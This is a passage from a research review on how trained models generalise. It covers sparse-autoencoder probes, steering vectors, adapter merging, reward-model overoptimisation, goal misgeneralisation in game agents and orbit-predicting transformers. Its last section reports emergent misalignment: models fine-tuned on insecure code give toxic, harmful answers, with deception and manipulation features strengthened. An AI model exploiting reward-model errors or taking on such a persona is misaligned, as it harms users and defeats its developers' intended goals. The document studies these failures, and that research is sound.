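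*takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, an informal account of the 113-dataset study, describes how promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers compared them with stronger conventional methods.

### An autoencoder's own training data

The DeepMind team first trained its SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without replies from the chat model. Further training on real chat data improved the probes built on these SAEs but closed only about half of the gap to linear probes. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did no better, so the training distribution explains only part of the failure.

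*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs that differed only in their random seed and found that each had some features without a match in the others. Longer training made the sets of features more similar. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs can perform well on functional tests with less data than researchers typically use, but that more data continues to increase agreement between separately trained SAEs. Random samples of training data gave better reconstruction, while more varied samples often produced features that were easier to label automatically.

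Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

One proposed remedy, used in *FaithfulSAE* (2025), is to train the SAE on text the model itself generated, so that the SAE doesn't learn patterns from text foreign to the model. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that SAEs also have trouble with new combinations of familiar concepts, as do linear probes.

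The earlier example of superposition, with features A, B and C in two dimensions, shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data contain A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. The weights (1, 0.577) give a probe for A with

score = amount of A − amount of C.

This probe is perfect on the training data, but when A and C occur together, it detects A only if A is stronger than C. The model still represents both concepts exactly as before. Adding the new combination to the training data would not fully solve the problem, because no linear probe can detect A correctly in all three pairs at every strength. In both rows of the earlier table, by contrast, a joint probe succeeds.

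In a similar toy example, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that even SAEs trained with the right feature values could not reconstruct the new pair. Sparse coding, an older method, recovered all the features. It runs a new search for each input to find the few features that best explain it, instead of using one trained encoder for all inputs. This result doesn't show that sparse coding would fix the failures in Gemma.

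### Steering vectors on other inputs and prompts

A steering vector can have opposite effects on two inputs from the same dataset. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They multiplied the vector by a number λ, which they varied from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the logit difference between the answer that shows the target behaviour and the other answer. The slope of this difference against λ is the steerability. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

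In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. The average slope can hide this. If 60% of questions have a slope of 1.5 and 40% have a slope of −1, the average is still positive, at 0.5.

Part of the variation depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was option A or B. Steering worked better when the answer was B in a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A in one about self-awareness. Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors encoded such details, but they had already randomised the order of the options, so a consistent difference between A and B should mostly have cancelled out of the average. The model's later layers may instead respond differently to the same vector depending on the prompt. This could be tested with a vector made from questions without lettered options, since any remaining bias towards A or B would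 have to come from the model's response.

The researchers also applied each vector to prompts with added instructions to show or suppress the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on these too, with a rank correlation of 0.891 across datasets and prompt changes in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. On average they worked less well, especially in Qwen. To separate a poor vector from a prompt that is hard to steer with any vector, Tan and colleagues used the ratio

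relative steerability = slope with the original vector / slope with a vector made from the new prompts,

with both slopes measured on the new prompts. If the slopes are 0.6 and 1.2, the original vector has lost half of the achievable effect. If both are 0.3, it has lost nothing, and the weak effect comes from the new setting. Transfer tended to be better between prompts where the unsteered model behaved similarly, though the correlation was weak. This is inconvenient, because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

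Later work found warning signs in the activations used to make the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how closely the individual differences agree with their average:

agreement = average cosine similarity between each difference and v.

If half of the differences are (1, 2) and half are (1, −2), then v is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.45. The vector represents what the examples share but misses most of the difference between the two answers in each one. Steering was more reliable when agreement was high and when activations for the two kinds of answer formed clearly separate groups. Researchers can check both before steering. Low agreement may also indicate that the model represents the behaviour in several ways within one dataset.

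A steering vector that has no effect on the data used to make it may still work on other data, so researchers who test it only on the original data may discard a useful vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make models acknowledge in their written reasoning that a cue in the prompt had influenced them. In Gemma-3 12B, the size of the effect depended mainly on the cue and questions used for testing, and much less on those used to make the vector. Vectors from every dataset increased acknowledgement on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, including vectors that had no effect on the data they came from.

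## What happens when adapters and reward models are put to new uses?

Like a steering vector, an adapter changes a model with little compute. A steering vector adds the same numbers to the model's activations for every prompt, whereas an adapter uses extra weights, so what it adds depends on the input. People publish adapters and combine them for tasks the adapters weren't trained on. Developers train reward models to compare ordinary answers and then search for the answers that score highest, which also takes the reward models beyond their training.

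### How people combine adapters

The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Training leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adjusts two much smaller matrices, A and B:

adapted weights = W + s·BA,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A might have 16 rows and B 16 columns. Together they would contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. For an input x, A reduces x to 16 numbers, and B turns these into a vector that the layer adds to its usual output.

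The simplest way to combine two adapters for the same model is to add their updates, ΔW₁ = s₁B₁A₁ and ΔW₂ = s₂B₂A₂:

merged weights = W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂.

Setting both λs to 0.5 averages the updates. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) compares this with more elaborate methods. TIES drops the smallest changes, picks the dominant sign for each weight and averages only the changes with that sign. LoraHub tunes the λs on a few examples of the new task. Arrow keeps the adapters separate and, at every layer, routes each token to the adapters whose weights best match the token's activations.

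The result of merging adapters also depends on whether one merges the products BA or the matrices A and B separately. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) points out that different pairs of matrices can give the same update, which makes no difference until adapters interact. In one dimension, B = 2 with A = 3 and B = −2 with A = −3 both give an update of 6. Averaging the As and Bs separately gives 0 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the products gives 6.

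### Combining two facts

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs*, trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live, then asked where a person's spouse lives. In the main tests, the names and cities were real but the relationships were false, so the answers could not have come from the models' earlier training. With Arrow routing, six models with 3 to 70 billion weights were right only 1% to 8.8% of the time, even when prompted to reason step by step.

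Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer transformer. An adapter that teaches this model one fact changes its output by

change = (new answer − old answer) × overlap with the training prompt.

Suppose one adapter is trained on the fact that Ana's spouse is Ben, and another on the fact that Ben lives in Oslo. The question "Where does Ana's spouse live?" partly overlaps with both training prompts. If the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.3 (invented numbers), the combined adapters add 0.6 to the score for "Ben" and 0.3 to the score for "Oslo". Because the model never looks up where Ben lives, it would raise the score for "Oslo" in much the same way if the question were about someone with a different spouse.

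The proof covers only one layer, whereas a real language model could look up the two facts in successive layers or write down the first before looking up the second. The experiments are therefore the stronger evidence. They also show what makes the combination work:

| Added to the adapters' training data | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–9% |
| Two-step questions about invented people, with answers only | 1–12% |
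| The same with written reasoning, in one adapter | 9–35% |
| The same with written reasoning, in both adapters | 74–95% |
| Written reasoning about other pairs of relations, in both adapters | 43–92% |

The last row is the clearest success on a new task. One adapter's extra examples combined marriage with place of study, and the other's combined parentage with place of residence, so neither adapter had practised the combination in the test. Both had practised chaining two facts in writing. (Mondorf and colleagues also got a third ability from some pairs of circuits, but those circuits came from one model and had trained together.)

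Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics. They trained one adapter on word problems and another on versions with one extra clause, then tested the two together on versions with two extra clauses. Averaging the adapters lowered a 7-billion-weight mathematics model's accuracy from 68% to 34%, and combining them with Arrow lowered it to 27%. A small general-purpose model improved, but only from 5% to 10% at best. The researchers suspect that the adapters' plain-language solutions suppressed the mathematics models' tendency to calculate with code. That could happen with a single adapter too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of combining them.

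### Do public adapters help with new tasks?

Liu and colleagues collected 958 published adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tried to use them on 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples of each. Their own method picked the 30 adapters that did best on the task and tuned a separate coefficient for each adapter in each weight matrix.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model with a prompt | 46.7% |
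| Plain average of 30 random public adapters | 49.6% |
| Tuned merge of 30 public adapters | 65.2% |
| New adapter trained on the same 100 examples | 65.7% |
| Tuned merge of the new adapter and public ones | 67.5% |
| Tuned merge of the new adapter and random numbers | 67.2% |

Training a new adapter on the same examples improves on the base model as much as the tuned merge does. The public adapters add very little to the merge, since replacing their weights with random numbers lowers its score by only 0.3 points. Tuning thousands of coefficients is itself a form of training, and Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the extra gain comes from a regularising effect, which limits overfitting, although ordinary regularisation methods such as dropout did not match it.

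Useful transfer occurred when the pool contained closely related adapters. When Liu and colleagues replaced the public adapters with ones they had trained on the study's other tasks, merging consistently did better. This advantage almost disappeared when they left out the most relevant ones. Earlier successes may therefore have depended on carefully prepared collections of adapters.

Other methods of combining adapters have had some success. In *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression* (2026), adapters trained on ten vision tasks and then merged averaged 87.1% on ten others, compared with 76.8% for task arithmetic, which adds scaled updates. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) chooses and weights adapters separately for each input and reports that destructive interference was not a dominant effect.

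Some public adapters may not suit the model they are meant to modify. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked a random sample of 80, and only 7.5% passed for their declared base model. Two-thirds of those that loaded had a base-model mismatch. An adapter on the wrong base model receives unfamiliar internal states even before it is merged. Naively merging adapters that had passed the audit still lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Halving the updates kept GSM8K accuracy close to its unmerged level.

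### Why is interference hard to foresee?

Within one layer, the effects of two adapters simply add up:

(W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)x = Wx + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x.

If x comes from the first adapter's task, ΔW₂x is interference. Training the second adapter may have put little constraint on this term, because inputs like x may not have occurred in its data. The sum then passes through nonlinear functions, where the effects no longer add. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is −3 in the base model, and the adapters add 4 and 1 to it (invented numbers):

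| Model | Weighted sum | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −3 | 0 |
| Base with adapter 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Base with adapter 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with both | 2 | 2 |

Adapter 2 has no effect on this neuron in the base model, but it doubles the neuron's output when adapter 1 is present. Testing adapter 2 alone would not reveal this.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, measured the same dependence in image classifiers. They fine-tuned copies of one model on six tasks and added a fraction of one copy's weight changes to another copy. To forecast the effect, they calculated how fast the outputs would start to change as the update was added. The forecast calculated at the model receiving the update pointed in nearly the same direction as the actual change (a cosine similarity of 0.949), while the forecast calculated at the original pretrained model had a similarity of only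 0.122. The direction of the forecast had typically turned by more than 45 degrees within about 20 steps of fine-tuning.

When 40% of an update was added, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the forecast made at the receiving model, but only 0.12 with the similarity of the two weight updates. For complete merges, one calculation was too crude, but two along the path from the receiving model to the merged one recovered nearly all of the change. Interference is therefore fairly predictable given both the update and the model that will receive it. The evidence for language models with LoRA comes only from pilot experiments, in which forecasts made at the pretrained model were better than in vision but still worse than those made at the receiving model.

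In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that whether an adapter survives a merge depends mainly on the adapter itself. They trained hundreds of adapters that each corrected one factual error, and merged each with many random sets of others. Adapters that had survived every merge also survived merges with fragile ones. But the researchers had selected these adapters for their robustness, so the result is weaker evidence about adapters that survive only some merges.

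The best predictor of survival was how close the base model already was to the right answer. The size of an adapter's weight changes correlated only weakly with survival (about 0.1). This fits Hidekel and Raviv's finding better than it first appears, because in both studies simple measurements of the weight updates predicted little without information about the rest of the model.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, warn that three adapters can conflict even if every pair looks safe. For example, if each adds 0.4 to a neuron that becomes active above 1, any two add only 0.8, but all three add 1.2 and activate it. *Latent Merger* (2026) found that joining adapters at full strength became unstable as their number grew, while aggressive downscaling weakened each one's contribution.

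### From ranking answers to choosing them

A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Its training data are pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. As *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes, the usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that answer a beats answer b = σ(score of a − score of b).

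If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the probability that the first is preferred is σ(1), or about 73%. Training fits these score differences for the kinds of answers in the training pairs, which typically come from an existing language model. It constrains the scores of unusual answers much less.

Developers then use the scores to improve a language model's answers. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods change which answers the reward model scores.

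Choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest can also make rare errors common. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a higher score than any good answer. These errors would barely affect the reward model's accuracy on a random test. But the chance that best-of-n picks a flawed answer is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 1,000.

### The overoptimisation curves

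Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising answers for a reward model affects their quality. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the true standard and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for the proxy and tracked how the gold reward changed.

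The gold reward first rose and then fell. They described it as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original distributions of answers. With the original average set to 0, the curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are positive constants fitted to the data. They depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

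To find the peak for best-of-n, write the curve as αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β).

Substituting this back gives a maximum reward of α²/(4β). The curve returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each d corresponds to a number of samples. With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2:

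| d | KL divergence | Approximate n | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

In this example, 22,000 samples would give no better answers than six. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The distances are not comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be exact near that point.

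Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted well. A curve fitted to past behaviour can therefore predict the average decline without knowledge of how the reward model works, but it doesn't indicate which errors will cause the decline.

The researchers offer an interpretation of the two constants. If the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent random noise, some of the optimisation selects for lucky noise. When the rewards and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward rises only half as much as the proxy score. It still keeps rising, so this kind of noise can explain a low α but not a peak. The researchers attribute β mostly to failures outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model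 might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve for overoptimization also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so the problem doesn't depend on having a separate reward model.

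More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support:

gain ≤ spread of gold rewards × √(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Doubling the useful K means roughly squaring pM, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

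Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. Their gold model had 70 billion weights and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), but log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the square root. They added comparisons by adding prompts, so the benefit may come partly from the greater variety of prompts.

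### What do reward models respond to?

Reward models can fail even when nothing is being optimised against them. *reWordBench* (2025), from Meta, changed their inputs in ways that should not affect the meaning or the ranking of the answers. The accuracy of leading reward models fell substantially, in some cases to well below chance, which means the models systematically preferred the worse answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) attributes such failures to superficial formatting cues and accidental features of the training data. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores also made them more robust to other kinds of changes.

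Standard benchmarks can miss these weaknesses. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compared ten reward models on the cases where they disagreed most, and their ranking changed considerably. This test resembles optimisation more closely than a test on random answers does, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree.

There is also some evidence from the related value models, which estimate during reinforcement learning how well an unfinished answer will turn out. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that a conventional value model became less reliable as the language model moved away from its starting point. It also reports that a value model that generates its evaluation as text stayed more reliable, and that its advantage grew as the test data became less familiar.

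Researchers have only recently begun to look inside reward models. *SAFER* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to study how reward models judge safety, notes that most earlier work with this aim concerned models that generate text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that people can trace each score to a small number of features. If one of these features responded to length, developers could see that it was raising the scores of long answers. But a feature's label that fits ordinary answers may not fit optimised ones, just as the "living room" label did not fit its feature when the text was in French.

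### Unfamiliar states and selected errors

An adapter in a merged model receives internal states that did not occur in its own training or in that of the other adapters. Nobody selected those states to make the adapter fail, so the effect can be harmful, negligible or even useful. Developers who tune the λs on labelled examples are searching for combinations that produce fewer errors.

Optimising against a reward model selects the answers with the highest scores, which include those the reward model overrates most. A low error rate on random answers is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is safe to optimise against. By contrast, testing a merged model on typical inputs does measure how it will perform on similar inputs.

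Developers can reduce the problem by collecting new comparisons of the optimised model's answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit for reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds would raise the final gold reward by

β·d·log k.

With β = 0.2, d = 10 and four rounds, the gain would be about 2.8. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so retraining would not recover the reward lost to random noise. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

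## What does misgeneralisation of a whole model look like from inside?

Overoptimisation exploits errors in a reward model, but a trained model can also follow the wrong rule even when its reward was always correct. In misgeneralisation, the model stays competent on new inputs but follows a rule other than the one its designers intended, so it does badly by their measure.

### Losing a skill or following another rule

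*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes misgeneralisation from loss of ability. Suppose an agent (a network that chooses actions) has always found its goal in one corner of a maze, and someone moves the goal. An agent that walks efficiently to the old corner has misgeneralised, while one that wanders has lost its ability to navigate. Neither earns any reward, so their scores don't distinguish the two failures.

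Their formal test compares two explanations of the path that the network takes. One treats the network as an agent pursuing some goal, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed table of responses:

P(path | agent) = sum over goals of P(goal) × P(path | goal),

P(path | device) = sum over tables of P(table) × P(path | table).

If the reward is low and the agent explanation gives the higher probability on average, the network has misgeneralised. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it met a memorised route. The researchers built these paths to fit the two descriptions, so the result shows only that the definition works as intended. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments.

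### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so the reward favoured neither, just as nothing in the two-weight example favoured averaging over copying.

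The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in it.

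Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the network computes. Its shared layers feed two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help determine how the actor changes.

The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an actor whose behaviour matched the critic's estimates would have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through all 114 times it reached the wall.

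The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, even though they trained together and shared most of their layers. Someone who had inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. The researchers did these experiments after seeing the agents run past the coin. The experiments show what each output responds to, but not which components produce the movement to the right.

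Colour can also be a proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way). Training had given no information about whether colour or shape mattered, so this is misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

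In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

### Finding the cheese in a maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents tended to go to the corner. Varying the cheese's position during training helped less than varying the coin's position in CoinRun, since the agents kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

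Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights. It had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors:

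- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
- from the separating square to the cheese, in steps
- from the separating square to the cheese, in a straight line

The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when the researchers accounted for the number of steps. The network therefore seems to respond to cheese that is close on the screen, even if the route to it is long.

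About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By looking at these channels, Mini and colleagues found 11 with high activations at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses them to locate the cheese, they replaced the activations of all 11 with those from another maze. The network's most likely action at the separating square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% would be close to zero if the channels affected behaviour only through the position of the cheese, so they must carry some other information too.

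The researchers could also redirect the network by setting one of its 32,768 activations at that layer to 5.5. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

score = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n),

where the p's are the probabilities of the n actions on the direct path to the square. The average score on small mazes was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. On a ten-step path, scores of this size would mean a 1.3% or 2.6% chance of taking exactly that path, so the control was only partial. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than either intervention, so the network must have other components that respond to cheese.

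The 11 channels work outside their training distribution, because they track cheese in parts of the maze where it never appeared during training. The network can therefore evidently detect the cheese even when it goes to the corner instead. The misgeneralisation comes from how later parts of the network weigh the cheese against a learned tendency to go to the corner, which is a proxy for reaching the cheese. Mini and colleagues did not trace this to particular components.

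The researchers knew about the failure before they looked inside the network. The internal evidence let them predict the effects of changing the channels, but they used only distances in the maze to predict whether the unmodified network would go to the cheese or the corner.

### Orbits without Newton

A model can also predict its training data almost perfectly and still fail on a closely related task. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where planets would be. Newton's laws explained the ellipses through forces and also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which kind of knowledge a transformer gets from orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99%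 of the variation in position.

Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how the model generalises from a few examples of a new task. It depends on the idea of a state, which is everything that matters about a situation according to the proposed theory. For Newtonian orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The test has four steps:

1. Invent a task in which the right output depends only on the state, and generate 100 examples.
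2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on them.
3. Record the copy's outputs on new inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 invented tasks, and check whether inputs with similar states consistently get similar outputs and inputs with different states get different ones.

In a simpler example, a counter starts at position 1 on a line. The sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both move it to position 3. A model that generalises by position should give both sequences the same output after fine-tuning, whatever outputs the invented task assigns to the positions.

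The orbit model did badly on this test, often giving similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. They applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five samples of solar systems. Each sample produced a different formula. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same method found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true state.

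These results fit the definition of misgeneralisation poorly, because five unrelated formulas are not a competent alternative rule. The researchers' results for the board game Othello are a clearer example. Models trained on lists of moves proposed legal moves about 90% of the time or more. But on invented tasks, the pretrained transformer was no better than an untrained one at giving the same output for the same board (0.703 compared with 0.708, where 1 is perfect). The pretrained models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to write out the board, the boards it got wrong often still had the right set of legal moves. The set of legal moves is a good enough proxy for the board when predicting the next move.

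### Did the model lack the physics, or did the test remove it?

One objection is to how the orbit model receives positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that tokens for neighbouring bins start with unrelated vectors, so the model has to learn from data that they are close together. In the published model, the best linear prediction of position from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without an accurate map of positions can't calculate distances reliably, let alone gravity.

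They measured how the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D, using a simpler dataset of one-dimensional waves:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on orbits with continuous coordinates, which need no tokens. They added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The models still didn't necessarily learn Newton's approach. What linear probes could read from their activations depended on how many earlier positions the models could use:

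| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the models represented the ellipse better than the force and predicted orbits more accurately. Selecting a model for its predictions would therefore favour the one that represents force less well. Vafa and colleagues' model had long contexts, so it may also have relied on fitting curves. However, Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits and did not find curve fitting in the original model.

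Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, make a different objection, that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of getting the force from the model on 50 new test sets:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model's activations | 0.91 |
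| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

They also examined the neurons that changed most during fine-tuning. These neurons' activations became less related to the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but no less related to mass. In the fine-tuning data, every star had the same mass. Internò and colleagues think such narrow data led the optimiser to discard quantities that weren't needed there.

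Fine-tuning can also lead us to overestimate what the original model had learned. In simulations of exploding stars, where the original models predicted poorly, linear probes on the unchanged models reached a correlation of only about 0.2 with internal energy. Fully fine-tuning a model raised this to 0.71, apparently by teaching it the task.

These objections weaken the claim that the orbit model had no information about forces, but they do less to show that the model is useful as a tool. A linear probe shows that the force can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. People normally adapt such models by fine-tuning them, so a model that loses its physics during fine-tuning still fails to apply it. The uniform star mass can't explain every failure, because Vafa and colleagues got their five formulas after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different star masses.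 They also tried an easier version with two bodies of similar mass, in which the model saw some labelled points from every test orbit. It still gave a wrong law, in which the force fell exponentially with distance.

The cause of the orbit model's failure is therefore still unclear. The poor map, a preference for fitting curves and damage from fine-tuning could all contribute. Other researchers found the internal evidence for each possible cause after Vafa and colleagues reported the behaviour.

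### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can also change far more than its data seem to require. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on coding answers that contained security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

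In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the data presented it as educational. Learning to write vulnerable code is therefore not enough to cause the effect. The context also has to make the vulnerable answer look like something a harmful or careless assistant would write.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes a widely used framework in which a language model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from its original training text, and later training selects and refines one of them. Training on insecure code might shift the model towards a persona that also behaves badly on other tasks. The framework does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether that persona will account for everything the model does.

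*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises earlier work by several groups that found internal evidence for this. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found single features resembling personas that could increase or reduce the misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that separately trained misaligned models had nearly the same direction for misalignment in their activations. Other researchers found that training on different narrow tasks changes overlapping sets of weights.

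*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four open models before and after such fine-tuning. Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while those related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Steering single features produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62% in models that had not had the harmful training. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought their rates of misaligned answers almost back to the original level.

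They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining dataset for the passages most closely connected to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features developed during pretraining and that fine-tuning strengthened them.

### Why would a general change be easier to learn?

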